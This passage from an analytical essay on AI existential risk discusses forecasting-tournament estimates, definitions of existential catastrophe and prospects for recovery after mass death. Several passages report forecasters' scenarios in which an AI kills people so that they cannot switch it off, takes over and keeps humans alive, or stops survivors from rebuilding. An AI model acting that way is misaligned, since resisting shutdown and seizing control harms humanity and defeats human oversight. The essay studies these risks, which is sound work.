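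The experts were not a random sample of the field. The organisers advertised for participants in a post titled *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament* on a web forum for effective altruism, a movement in which many people see AI as a leading danger. According to readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, who cited the full report, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

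Selection may also have worked in the other direction. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, says the most worried experts may have been too busy working on the dangers to spend 50 hours forecasting them. Three superforecasters also told him they were not taking part because they thought the experts were wrong.

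The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. In the last stage, each team saw other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants explained their reasoning throughout, and the organisers gave cash prizes to those whose comments were voted most useful by their teammates.

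Paying participants for accuracy was harder to arrange for the long-run questions, because a bonus payable in 2100 would motivate nobody. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had already identified slow feedback as a basic problem in this area. Participants instead earned money on these questions by predicting other people's answers. Hadshar calls the long-run forecasts "incentivized", but Karger explains that participants received no payment for their own long-run probabilities, which are the ones the institute mainly reports.

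#### The two definitions

Participants gave separate probabilities for an AI catastrophe and AI extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100. An AI catastrophe meant that AI caused the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, the same scale as in LEAP's larger question. AI extinction meant that AI caused human extinction or reduced the world's population below 5,000.

Under these definitions, every extinction is also a catastrophe, even if it happens gradually. To fall from 8 billion to 5,000 between 2022 and 2100, the population would have to shrink by about 60% every five years on average, so well over 10% of people would have to die in at least one five-year period. Dividing a single forecaster's probability of extinction by their probability of catastrophe therefore gives the probability they assign to extinction by 2100 if a catastrophe happens by then.

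### Extinction as a share of catastrophe

The median answers are below. The "share" rows divide extinction by catastrophe.

| By | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters: catastrophe | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Superforecasters: extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Superforecasters: share | 1% | 4% | 18% |
| AI experts: catastrophe | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI experts: extinction | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
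| AI experts: share | 6% | 22% | 25% |

These medians suggest that both groups expected most AI catastrophes by 2100 to leave survivors, but about a fifth or a quarter to cause extinction.

Extinction risk is a much smaller share of catastrophic risk at earlier dates, above all among superforecasters. A plausible reason is that killing everyone would take a far more capable system than killing a tenth of humanity, and forecasters expected such systems late in the century, if at all. The growth in the medians after 2050 fits this explanation. Between 2050 and 2100, the superforecasters' medians rise by 1.40 percentage points for catastrophe and 0.35 for extinction, a share of 25%. The AI experts' medians rise by 7 and 1.9 points, a share of 27%. These shares are rough, partly because an extinction after 2050 could follow from a catastrophe before it. Still, the groups seem to disagree much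 more about how likely a catastrophe after 2050 is than about how likely it would be to kill everyone.

The 2030 figures deserve less weight because the superforecasters' probability is so low, at 0.0001% (one in a million). Karger points out that there is very little research on whether people can forecast accurately at such low probabilities. A share calculated from two numbers this small could be off by a factor of ten, and nobody would be able to tell.

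All six shares are ratios of medians, so the caution about AI's share of the total in LEAP applies here too. If three experts put catastrophe at 4%, 12% and 30%, and extinction at 3%, 0.6% and 15% respectively, their medians would match the tournament's 12% and 3%. The ratio of those medians is 25%, but the median of the experts' individual shares would be 50%. If they instead put catastrophe at 5%, 12% and 60%, and extinction at 0.25%, 3% and 6%, the medians would be the same, but the median share would be 10%.

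The share also depends on whose answers are used. Among the fifth of superforecasters who were best at predicting other people's forecasts, the medians by 2100 were 1.82% for catastrophe and 0.088% for extinction, a share of 5%. The catastrophe figure is close to that of superforecasters in general, but the extinction figure is less than a quarter of theirs. The equivalent group of AI experts, which had only five people, gave 3% and 0.24%, a share of 8%. Skill at predicting other people's forecasts is weak evidence of skill at forecasting risks by 2100, but these results show that the share is less stable than it appears in the table.

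### How far apart the two groups were

The AI experts' and superforecasters' estimates of risk by 2100 differ by about 10 percentage points for AI catastrophe and fewer than 3 points for AI extinction. The ratio between the estimates is larger for extinction, though, with the experts' figure about eight times the superforecasters', compared with between five and six times for catastrophe. The ratios differ more for risk by 2050, where the experts' figure is seven times as high for catastrophe and 37 times as high for extinction.

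Karger advises choosing the measure according to its use. In a cost-benefit calculation that multiplies the probability of extinction by the value of what would be lost, an eightfold difference in probability makes an eightfold difference in the result. For a government that wants to keep the risk of catastrophe below a fixed level, such as 5%, the difference in percentage points matters more. The risk is already below 5% on the superforecasters' figures, but the government would have to cut it by more than half on the experts' figures.

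Months of argument did little to bring superforecasters and AI experts together. Before they saw anyone else's answers, superforecasters put the probability of AI extinction by 2100 at 0.5% and AI experts put it at 6%. Their final estimates were 0.38% and 3%. The gap in percentage points halved, but the experts' estimate was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve. Karger doesn't put much weight on the change, which could have come from the news as easily as from persuasion. Karger and colleagues conclude that neither group materially changed the other's views.

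The two groups gave virtually the same probability of extinction from natural causes outside human control, such as asteroids, at about 0.004%, so the experts did not simply inflate every small probability. For asteroids, both groups could start from astronomers' data on past impacts. But participants who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for pandemics and nuclear weapons, so part of the disagreement may be about how fragile the world is in general.

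### AI compared with nuclear war and pandemics

The step from catastrophe to extinction looks very different for other dangers. These are the superforecasters' medians by 2100:

| Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| Engineered and natural pathogens | 1.8% | 0.012% | 0.7% |
| Natural causes such as asteroids | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 9% |
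| Any cause | 9.05% | 1% | 11% |

The pathogen figures come from a separate survey after the tournament, because the institute's funders worried that open discussion could spread dangerous ideas. Each is the sum of two medians, which makes it less reliable than the other figures.

Whether superforecasters ranked AI or nuclear weapons as the bigger danger depended on the outcome. They thought a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but extinction by AI about five times as likely as extinction by nuclear weapons. The 2008 respondents similarly thought nuclear war more likely than AI to kill a billion people, but much less likely to cause extinction.

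This reversal may have affected how the forecasters would spend money. After the tournament, superforecasters gave nuclear risk the largest share of a hypothetical $50 billion, with AI second, but they put AI first when dividing $10,000 or the time of 100 researchers. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as underfunded at the margin, even if it needed less money in total. The wording could also have contributed, because the $50 billion was for "catastrophic risk avoidance" and the $10,000 was for "X-risk avoidance". But the wording can't be the whole explanation, because the superforecasters had put AI first for the $50 billion in a survey before the tournament.

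### Why forecasters thought mass death likelier than extinction

Each team wrote up the main arguments behind its members' forecasts, and Hadshar summarises them. Many apply to both catastrophe and extinction, such as arguments about whether governments would regulate AI well or whether anyone would build a sufficiently advanced system. A few are specifically about whether mass death would lead to extinction.

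The most important of these is that an AI would have little reason to make the great effort of finding and killing the millions of people who live in remote places. Some forecasters also thought that killing everyone would be extremely hard logistically and that people would defend themselves. Some teams suggested that even an AI that wanted resources might look for them in space, which would give it even less reason to hunt down the last survivors.

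Some forecasters on the opposing side argued that an AI would not need to hunt anyone. It might make the Earth uninhabitable as a side effect of using up resources that humans depend on, or of changing the environment to suit itself, for example by cooling the planet. Others expected it to kill people deliberately so that they couldn't switch it off. They named engineered diseases, nuclear weapons, tiny robots and technologies not yet invented as possible means, and noted that an AI might have to succeed only once.

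The remoteness argument seems strong if an attack is limited but weak if the AI can change the whole planet. How much remoteness lowers the chance of extinction thus depends on how powerful the AI is, which fits the rise in the share between 2030 and 2100. Remoteness offers no protection against losing control. The tournament had no question about that outcome, but the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 participants in a smaller follow-up about existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group gave it a 20% chance and the sceptical group 0.12%.

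### Metaculus's Ragnarök questions

Participants in the tournament gave two probabilities, and readers have to divide one by the other to get the ratio. A question writer can also ask for the ratio directly. Tamay's *Ragnarök Question Series*, on the forecasting site Metaculus, asks forecasters whether AI would be the cause if a global catastrophe happened. A related question asks whether an AI catastrophe, if one happened, would reduce the human population by 95% or more. Here, a catastrophe means a fall in population of more than 10%.

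In autumn 2024, the median forecast among 368 forecasters was a 35% chance that AI would be the cause, and the mean was 40%. If AI caused a catastrophe, the community put the chance of a 95% loss at 65%. The equivalent figure for a biological catastrophe was 8%.

Anyone can combine such answers with their own view of how likely a catastrophe is:

P(AI causes a 95% loss) = P(catastrophe) × P(AI is the cause, given a catastrophe) × P(95% loss, given an AI catastrophe)

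Someone who puts the chance of a global catastrophe this century at 10% and accepts both Metaculus figures gets 10% × 35% × 65%, or about 2.3%. The design makes forecasters think about how a disaster would unfold after the first 10% of people had died. It also shows whether two people who disagree about the chance of a catastrophe agree about what would follow.

The 65% is much higher than the tournament's 18% and 25%, but the outcomes differ. A loss of 95% would leave about 410 million people, roughly 80,000 times the tournament's limit for extinction. Someone could easily think that an AI catastrophe would probably kill 95% of humanity but would rarely kill everyone. The Metaculus question also refers to an AI "failure-mode", which suggests a system going wrong. If forecasters left out disasters in which people use AI as a weapon, they may have excluded many smaller catastrophes, as the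 2008 respondents perhaps did.

Metaculus forecasters also have an incentive to forecast as though most people will survive. They earn points when a question resolves, but the site probably wouldn't exist to award them if an AI catastrophe killed 95% of humanity. The 65% shows that many forecasters weren't following this incentive, but it doesn't show that their forecasts were right.

Older Metaculus forecasts, which Hadshar lists beside the tournament's results, put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 3.99% and of AI extinction at 1.9%. The extinction figure is 48% of the catastrophe figure, below the 65% for near-extinction but about double the tournament's shares. On any of these numbers, forecasters thought an AI catastrophe was much more likely than a pandemic to end in extinction or near-extinction.

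### What the 2025 accuracy results imply

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, as the first section mentioned, and the Forecasting Research Institute gives the details. These are the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
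| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

How strongly this favours the experts depends on how independent the four surprises were. If they were fully independent, the chance of all four would be the product of the individual probabilities, about 1 in 500 for the experts and 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters, which would give the experts a 65-fold advantage. But rapid improvement in language models lay behind all four. If they could only happen together, the chance of all four could be no higher than the lowest individual probability, 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters, and the advantage would be less than fourfold. The real advantage is probably closer to fourfold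 than to 65-fold.

The experts predicted AI progress better than the superforecasters did, but they did worse on green technology, where both groups expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. The experts may have done better on AI because they expect technology to advance quickly, rather than because they understood AI especially well. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat a simple rule that extends the current trend, which should lower confidence in forecasts for 2100.

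Evidence of faster AI progress has limited implications for the long-range answers. It should bring forward the dates when forecasters expect advanced AI, which were 2060 for the median superforecaster and 2046 for the median expert. A forecaster who gave a low probability for 2050 because advanced AI seemed far off therefore has reason to raise it. The effect should be largest for the earlier deadlines, because someone who already expected advanced AI well before 2100 has less reason to change their answer for that year.

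In a survey after the tournament, respondents estimated the chance of extinction by 2100, assuming that artificial general intelligence exists by 2070. Hadshar compares their answers with the same people's tournament forecasts and reports that the superforecasters' figure rose from 0.225% to 1% and the AI experts' figure from 2% to 6%. Some or all of the increase could come from a change in the question, though respondents may well have had AI in mind both times. The tournament question was about extinction caused by AI, while the later question, as Hadshar quotes it, was about "human extinction" with no cause given. In the tournament, superforecasters put extinction from any cause at 1% and experts across all fields put it at 6%, the same as the two later figures.

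Faster progress also doesn't resolve most of the disagreement between the groups. They largely agreed on what AI would be able to do but disagreed about its effects. AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. Karger's team found that the third of participants most worried about AI and the third least worried made similar short-run forecasts. An AI's high score on a mathematics test is evidence about when capable systems will arrive, but it is little evidence about whether governments would control them or whether an AI would make the effort to kill people in remote places.

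The next large set of questions comes due in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, it will be a much bigger surprise than any of the test scores. So far, the AI surprises don't seem to have pushed expert estimates of catastrophe above their 2022 level. The tournament's AI experts gave a 12% chance of a catastrophe by 2100, without assuming rapid progress. In 2026, LEAP's median expert gave 10% for a catastrophe of the same size by the same date, even assuming rapid progress. Different people answered, and the 2022 group was small, so the comparison can't show that experts have become less worried.

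## What makes a catastrophe existential

An existential catastrophe permanently destroys most of humanity's potential, but "permanently", "most", "humanity" and "potential" can each reasonably be read in more than one way.

### Four definitions

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorts risks by scope, which can be personal, local or global, and by intensity, which can be endurable or terminal. A stolen car is personal and endurable, while genocide is local and terminal. A life sentence also counts as terminal, even though the prisoner survives, because they can never live the life they hoped for. Existential risks are both global and terminal, meaning that the outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

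The second half of that definition extended the idea beyond extinction, but the definition still excludes many horrors. Bostrom classed a conventional world war and a Nazi-style empire lasting ten years as endurable, since humanity could eventually recover from either. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, calls this bar "incredibly and unnecessarily high". Bostrom did say that an endurable risk can still be very serious and quite unacceptable.

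*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) changed the earlier definition to require that extinction be "premature" and to specify that the potential in question is potential "for desirable future development". Under this definition, humanity's extinction at the eventual death of the universe need not count as an existential catastrophe. If humanity has achieved a reasonably large part of what it could by then, Bostrom calls the outcome an existential success.

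The word "desirable" shows that the definition depends on values. Bostrom listed four classes of existential catastrophe, all tied to "technological maturity", a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest possible. Humanity might die out before reaching maturity, stagnate below it forever, reach it in a hopelessly flawed way, or reach it and be ruined later. He thought that extinction and stagnation could be identified without a value judgement, but that calling a future flawed or ruined required one. An existential catastrophe in this sense doesn't have to be bad, since premature extinction counts even under theories of value that make it fairly benign. In 2002, by contrast, Bostrom had said that if it really were better not to exist, collective suicide would not be an existential disaster.

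The philosopher Toby Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, shortened the definition to "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He describes this as getting locked into a bad set of futures, such as a world without people, a world without civilisation, or a civilised world stuck in a terrible form. In a passage that Convergence Analysis quotes, he also includes cases where a "remote chance of recovery" remains. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses Ord's definition to separate "strict" loss of control over AI, which no later action could repair, from the forms that society could reverse.

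Five years earlier, Ord had co-written a more exact definition in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015). The paper describes a hypothetical dictatorship that takes over the world, leaving humanity only a slight chance of escape. It is unclear whether the takeover is existential under Bostrom's 2013 definition. It seems wrong to deny that it is, because people have the same reasons to prevent it as to prevent any existential catastrophe. But if humanity does escape, the loss wasn't permanent.

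Cotton-Barratt and Ord solve this by treating potential as a matter of degree. They define an existential catastrophe as an event that wipes out a large share of the future's expected value, which is the average value of all possible futures, weighted by likelihood. The takeover is then existential as soon as it happens, because it makes the good futures improbable. If the last hope of escape later disappears, that is another existential catastrophe. If people do escape, that is an existential "eucatastrophe", their term for a sudden large gain in expected value.

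### Why "extinction of the human species" fails

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) considers possible definitions one at a time, starting with the extinction of the human species. One problem with this definition is that the species will die out eventually whatever anyone does, so only an early extinction can be a catastrophe. Another is that membership of a species isn't what matters. If our distant descendants evolved into a new species, *Homo sapiens* would be extinct, but nobody would have lost anything.

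Small changes to the definition don't help much. If the catastrophe is defined as the end of intelligent life on Earth, people moving to better planets would count as one. Defining it as the end of intelligent life everywhere would exclude the death of everyone here if unrelated aliens lived on in another galaxy. Greaves settles on "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

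Even this version leaves out permanent tyranny and unrecoverable collapse. Greaves therefore uses early extinction as a yardstick and counts any event about as bad, or worse, as an existential catastrophe. This works only if early extinction is enormously bad, which some philosophers doubt. On some "person-affecting" views, for example, it is less clear that preventing future people from existing is a great loss. Other philosophers give far more weight to suffering than to happiness, or think humans do so much harm to animals that the world would be better off without us. Greaves assumes extinction is very bad and leaves open what yardstick the doubters should use.

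### The expected-value formula

Greaves measures the value of humanity's future as the amount that would be lost if everyone died immediately but painlessly. Defining an existential catastrophe as any event that destroys a large fraction of that value is too broad, because it would include ordinary acts that happen to have disastrous consequences much later. For example, helping a stranger across the road slightly changes whom they meet and when, which changes who is born, and a century later one of those people might become a permanent world dictator.

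One could insist that the loss lie within the event itself, but most of the loss from extinction or tyranny also comes later, spread over the whole future. Greaves doesn't think the strange verdict does any harm, since nobody could have foreseen the result. Still, the case gives some reason to use expected value, which a helpful act at a road crossing doesn't noticeably change. In simplified notation, an event C is an existential catastrophe if:

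E(V) − E(V | C) > α × [E(V) − E(V | X)]

V is the value of the future, E(V) is its expected value before the event, and E(V | C) is its expected value given that the event happens. X is immediate, painless extinction, so the term in square brackets is the total expected value that could be lost. The threshold α is the fraction of that total that counts as "large". Greaves suggests 90% but says 50% would also be reasonable.

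Suppose a disaster leaves a 95% chance that civilisation recovers fully and a 5% chance that it never recovers. The expected value of the future is 100 before the disaster and would be 0 after extinction, and we assume that a world that never recovers is also worth about 0. The expected value after the disaster is then 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 0 = 95, a loss of 5, which is far below either threshold. The disaster is therefore not an existential catastrophe when it happens, however many people it kills, but it does create an existential risk of 5%.

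Now suppose that a century later, another event ends the survivors' last chance of rebuilding. The expected value falls from 95 to 0, so that later event is the existential catastrophe. If the chance of recovery had been 5% instead of 95%, the disaster itself would have reduced the expected value by 95 and been existential, even if the survivors went on to recover. Under these assumptions, a disaster is existential when the chance of recovery falls below 50% (if α is 50%) or below 10% (if α is 90%).

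The chance of recovery might shrink gradually rather than through a single later event. If it fell by 10% each year, after fifty years it would be about 0.5% of its starting level. A test applied to each year's events would never detect an existential catastrophe, because no single year's loss would be large enough. Convergence Analysis thinks the term should cover slow losses like this. One of the alternative definitions Greaves considers would cover them, because it compares expected value at two dates rather than before and after an event.

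#### Bad news and bad events

The formula can also count the news of a catastrophe as a catastrophe. Suppose a dictatorship rules the world, and people reasonably see a 10% chance that it is permanent. If permanent tyranny is worth 0 and eventual freedom 100, the expected value is 90. Then someone leaks proof that the regime can never fall. The expected value drops to 0, so the leak counts as an existential catastrophe, even though it only revealed a loss that had already happened.

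Greaves would rather call the takeover the catastrophe. Her remedy, "counterfactual imaging", is to ask what the event itself would cause, holding everything else fixed. The leak doesn't make the regime permanent, so the expected value stays at 90.

#### Does "potential" add anything?

Most writers speak of lost potential rather than lost expected value. Greaves argues that the two are the same once "potential" is defined sensibly. If potential meant the value of the best future still possible, a dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown would not reduce it, because the best future could still happen. Potential could instead mean how well things would go if humanity acted as wisely as possible, but then many of the disasters people fear most would not count as lost potential, because they would result from humanity acting badly.

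A large loss of expected value need not be permanent, though. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century, all living in torment. The world then returns to normal. If the victims outnumbered all the people expected to live after 2200, the loss of expected value could match that from extinction. She calls the case unrealistic, but it is why her preferred definition specifies a permanent loss.

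### How large the loss has to be

Ord deliberately leaves the threshold vague, saying only that "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains". A loss of 60% would meet the first of these conditions but not the second. In the definition used here, "most" corresponds to an α of 50%. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, think this kind of ambiguity makes the usual definitions unfit for rigorous risk assessment. They ask how severe the destruction must be, and how likely it must be to be permanent.

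The exact threshold matters less if few possible futures fall near it. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) quotes Bostrom's remark that the concept is most useful when likely scenarios are either very good or very bad. In that case, almost every permanent loss is either very small or nearly total, so it makes little difference whether the threshold α is 50% or 90%.

The paper questions whether futures divide so neatly. For instance, groups with different values might divide up the resources of space, and some would use their share much better than others. Humanity could then end up with any fraction of the value of the best possible future. A permanent loss of 60% of that value would be existential under a 50% threshold but not under a 90% one, and a permanent loss of 30% would be existential under neither. The paper proposes a broader category, "grand challenges", for events around which people's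 decisions change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%, for better or worse.

### Whose potential counts

In his 2013 paper, Bostrom uses "humanity" as shorthand for Earth-originating intelligent life, meaning life capable of language, science, technology and cumulative culture. Ord also uses the word broadly, including any new moral agents that humans give rise to, in a passage quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*. He focuses on humans because they are the only beings known to respond to moral arguments, though he doesn't think only humans matter.

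Under these broad meanings, AI systems could kill every human without causing "extinction" in Bostrom's sense. If they went on to build a civilisation of their own, intelligent life from Earth would still exist, and whether the event was existential would depend on how much value the new civilisation contained. The 2022 forecasting tournament, by contrast, counted any AI-caused fall in the human population below 5,000 as extinction, regardless of what came after. An existential catastrophe can also happen without extinction. *Beyond Existential Risk* mentions an AI that takes over and keeps humans alive the way people keep giant pandas, in a future of almost no value.

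Greaves includes sentience in her definition because machines that felt nothing might not carry on what made human life valuable. Bostrom describes a similar future, rich and technologically advanced, in which unconscious machines have replaced everyone who could have enjoyed it. Greaves adds that a takeover by unfeeling machines need not be a catastrophe if they created many other beings with good lives.

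Taken literally, "Earth-originating intelligent life" includes a species that evolves millions of years after humans have died out. Convergence Analysis therefore prefers "humanity" and its "descendants", which excludes such a species as well as aliens. It acknowledges that an existential catastrophe under this definition might not be so bad, because others might make good use of the part of the universe that humans left behind. Cremer and Kemp would rather study the fate of *Homo sapiens*, partly because researchers can ask existing people what they want.

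### Beforehand or in hindsight

Philosophers call a judgement *ex ante* if it is made beforehand from probabilities, and *ex post* if it is based on what actually happens. Judged ex post, the disaster with a 95% chance of recovery was existential from its first day if civilisation never recovered, and was never existential if it did. Judged ex ante, the disaster was not existential, and if civilisation then failed to recover, only that failure was.

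Both approaches give an existential risk of 5% for that disaster, but their results can differ. Suppose a forecaster sees a 10% chance of a disaster that would leave civilisation with a 40% chance of recovery. Judged beforehand, with α at 50%, every such disaster is existential, so the existential risk is 10%. Judged in hindsight, only the disasters without a recovery count, so the risk is 10% × 60%, or 6%.

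The choice between hindsight and the expected-value formula matters more when an estimate has a deadline. If the disaster with a 95% chance of recovery struck in 2090 and recovery failed in 2190, the existential catastrophe would date from 2090 in hindsight, before a 2100 deadline, but from 2190 under the formula. Ord's own estimates for the next hundred years include delayed disasters such as climate change if the point of no return falls within the century.

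A judgement made beforehand also depends on which kind of probability is used. Bostrom uses the best subjective estimate available at the time. By that standard, the first atomic bomb test carried an existential risk because some people feared it would ignite the atmosphere, although physicists now know it couldn't have. Cotton-Barratt and Ord say they mean objective probabilities, which are simple for a coin toss but harder for politics. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, President Kennedy put the chance of all-out nuclear war between one in three and even. Greaves thinks there may be an objective chance behind such a figure, but it is unclear which science, such as psychology or political science, should supply it.

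Greaves prefers evidential probabilities, which are roughly those a reasonable person would hold based on the available evidence. These create a puzzle about past events. If a permanent tyranny began in 2010 and everyone has known about it since, people's expectations in 2023 already account for it, so under the formula it makes no difference. The natural reply is to judge the tyranny by the evidence people had just before it began.

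Greaves accepts that others could reasonably judge in hindsight whether a catastrophe was existential. Judging beforehand has a practical advantage for forecasters, who don't have to wait for the end of history to do it. It also makes the estimate of recovery crucial, and Sienicki and Sienicki warn that evidence of terrible damage is not evidence that the damage will last.

### Does "potential" assume a view of the good future?

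Cremer and Kemp mainly object that any definition based on potential or value ties the study of existential risk to one group's idea of a good future. They think the idea that dominates the field combines three uncommon beliefs: that we should maximise total well-being, that moving beyond human biology has great value, and that the distant future matters far more than the present. Their best example is a world where people live sustainably and as equals for a billion years without major new technology. Under Bostrom's 2013 classification, this is permanent stagnation and therefore an existential catastrophe, as is a nuclear war that kills everyone.

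Ord's definition seems more neutral because he leaves "potential" undefined. He suggests that humanity should first make itself safe and then decide what to aim for during a "Long Reflection". Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can tell whether humanity's potential is safe without some idea of what that potential is. They also see an advantage in Bostrom's openness about his values, because readers can easily reject stated values, whereas a vague definition may contain assumptions that even its author hasn't noticed.

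Defenders can answer that the central examples are bad on most moral views. According to a review of *The Precipice* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Ord gives a range of philosophical arguments for the importance of existential risk. Bostrom argues that extinction would frustrate many people's strongest wishes, violate a duty to pass on what earlier generations left us, and end what philosopher Robert Adams describes as the shared project of humanity's future. Greaves notes that even people who don't think extinction would be very bad are likely to regard a permanent totalitarian takeover as an existential catastrophe.

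Cremer and Kemp concede that most people would want to avoid extinction and that there are some futures almost nobody would choose. They suggest that researchers start by listing dystopias that most theories of value reject. They would also keep the study of extinction risk separate from the ethics of different kinds of society. They say the media repeatedly report Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe as a chance of extinction, a mistake this separation might prevent.

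The reply works for extinction and lasting oppression, but not for the billion-year plateau, which some people would call a tragedy and others a success. Calling the handover existential also requires a value judgement. People living comfortably under AI rule would have lost little if only well-being matters, but a great deal if self-government was a large part of what made their future worth having.

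Differences over what counts as existential can affect a risk estimate more than disagreements about the facts. Two forecasters might both see a 3% chance of extinction this century, a 2% chance of permanent tyranny and a 20% chance that humanity settles permanently into a comfortable plateau. One shares Bostrom's view of technological maturity, so she counts the plateau as an existential catastrophe and puts the total risk at 25%. The other would be content with the plateau and puts the risk at 5%.

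## Hard cases: recovery, lasting oppression and slow loss of control

Four outcomes are hard to classify as either a catastrophe or an existential catastrophe: a disaster that kills 90% of people, a tyranny that AI keeps in power forever, a slow loss of human influence, and moderate harms that build up until they cause a collapse. The first is the deadliest, but the evidence that humanity would recover is also strongest for it.

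### A disaster that kills 90% of people

Losing nine people in ten would be far worse than anything in recorded history. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europeans, and Europe's population took about two centuries to recover. A 90% loss today would leave about 800 million people, roughly the world's population in 1750. A loss that large would pass every death threshold described so far, but whether it would be existential depends on what the survivors and their descendants manage to do.

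Luisa Rodriguez (2020), in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, considered a disaster of this size that also wrecks infrastructure and causes something like a nuclear winter. She thinks humanity would be very unlikely to die out within a generation as a direct result. Repopulating the Earth would take only 100 to 1,000 survivors, with a reasonable balance of the sexes. She estimates that extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

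Part of Rodriguez's argument is that survivors would live in scattered groups, all of which would have to die out for humanity to go extinct. Suppose a worse disaster left 8 million people in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group had a 99% chance of dying out. The chance that all 800 would die out is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000, the chance is 45%, but she doubts that groups that large would be as likely to die out.

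The calculation assumes that each group's fate is independent of the others', and Rodriguez acknowledges that it underestimates the danger if that assumption is wrong. If there were a 5% chance of an event that no group could survive, extinction would be at least 5% likely, however many groups there were.

Survivors would also have to feed themselves. Rodriguez expects leftover food and supplies to give them a "grace period" in which to learn how. Some groups in the past have failed to learn, such as the Franklin expedition, whose more than 100 members died in the Arctic because they couldn't hunt as the local Inuit did. But she estimates that between one and two billion people are subsistence farmers, who mostly have the skills already. If 90% of them died, 100 to 200 million would remain. This part of the argument is plausible but not well tested, because she spent only five to ten hours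 on survival without modern food, water and power, and relied on popular books, newspaper articles and interviews.

#### Whether the survivors would rebuild

People could survive for a very long time without ever regaining an industrial society. In a separate draft, written in 2019 and 2020 and published more than two years later, Rodriguez assumed the worst case, in which survivors return to hunting and gathering and have to repeat the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

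Farming seems likely to return. People invented it independently in several regions after the last ice age, once the climate was stable. Industrialisation is harder to judge because it has started only once, in eighteenth-century Britain. It might also have started elsewhere given more time, but trade already linked much of the world and industry spread before anyone else could invent it. Ancient Rome and Song-dynasty China may have come close to industrialising, but historians disagree about what stopped them. Rodriguez's best guess is that if history ran again, industry would take 10,000 years to follow farming. Her pessimistic estimate is 90,000 years.

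Survivors would have a head start, though, with books, seed vaults, and engines to take apart. Rodriguez thinks that even with simple tools and fertiliser made from manure, wood ash and crushed bones, one farm worker could eventually feed five other people, freeing them for other work. Survivors would be worse off for natural resources, because earlier generations have already used up much of the easily reached coal. She expects recovery to be 3 to 90 times faster than the original process, taking 100 to 3,700 years on her more hopeful assumptions and 1,000 to 33,000 on her pessimistic ones.

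She then estimates the odds that humanity would last that long. She derives a 1 in 870,000 annual chance of natural extinction from how long the genus *Homo* has survived. She applies that rate to the recovery times and gets odds of recovery between 97% and 99.99%.

These odds offer limited reassurance because they cover only the risk of natural extinction before people industrialise again. They depend on the assumption that people who survive long enough will eventually industrialise, which a pessimist would doubt. Rodriguez warns that parts of the draft are probably substantially wrong, and says she now thinks permanent stagnation is somewhat more likely, mainly because of climate change. Extreme warming could make farming harder than it was for the first farmers, and temperatures might not return to current levels for hundreds of thousands of years.

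*Update on civilizational collapse research* raises a similar concern about losses below 90%. It concludes that a complete collapse, defined as failing to regain 1950s technology within 500 years, is unlikely in the short term. But a hotter climate, long-lived radioactive material or persistent diseases could lower the level of technology that survivors can sustain.

Grey and Segerie cite Rodriguez's 2020 work for the claim that unrecoverable collapse, including a failure to rebuild, has an extremely low probability. This evidence is easy to overstate because her 2020 article covers only extinction within a generation. It explicitly leaves out permanent stagnation, and it also leaves out a second disaster, such as a war among the survivors' descendants.

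Haydn Belfield, who wrote the chapter on recovery in the book *How Worlds Collapse*, also considers it unlikely that a collapse would be permanent or lead to extinction, though he doesn't rule out either. He thinks it matters more which political and ethical systems would dominate the recovered world. A disaster could be existential even if civilisation regained all its technology, because the rebuilt society could be a permanent tyranny.

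The case for recovery also assumes that the cause of the disaster goes away. Rodriguez expects survivors of a nuclear winter to need unusual ways of growing food for a decade at most. But an AI system that had deliberately killed 90% of humanity might still be running, and it could prevent the survivors from rebuilding anything that threatened it. The evidence on recovery would apply almost unchanged if terrorists used AI to design a virus, but it would be close to irrelevant if a hostile AI were in control.

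### A tyranny that nobody can end

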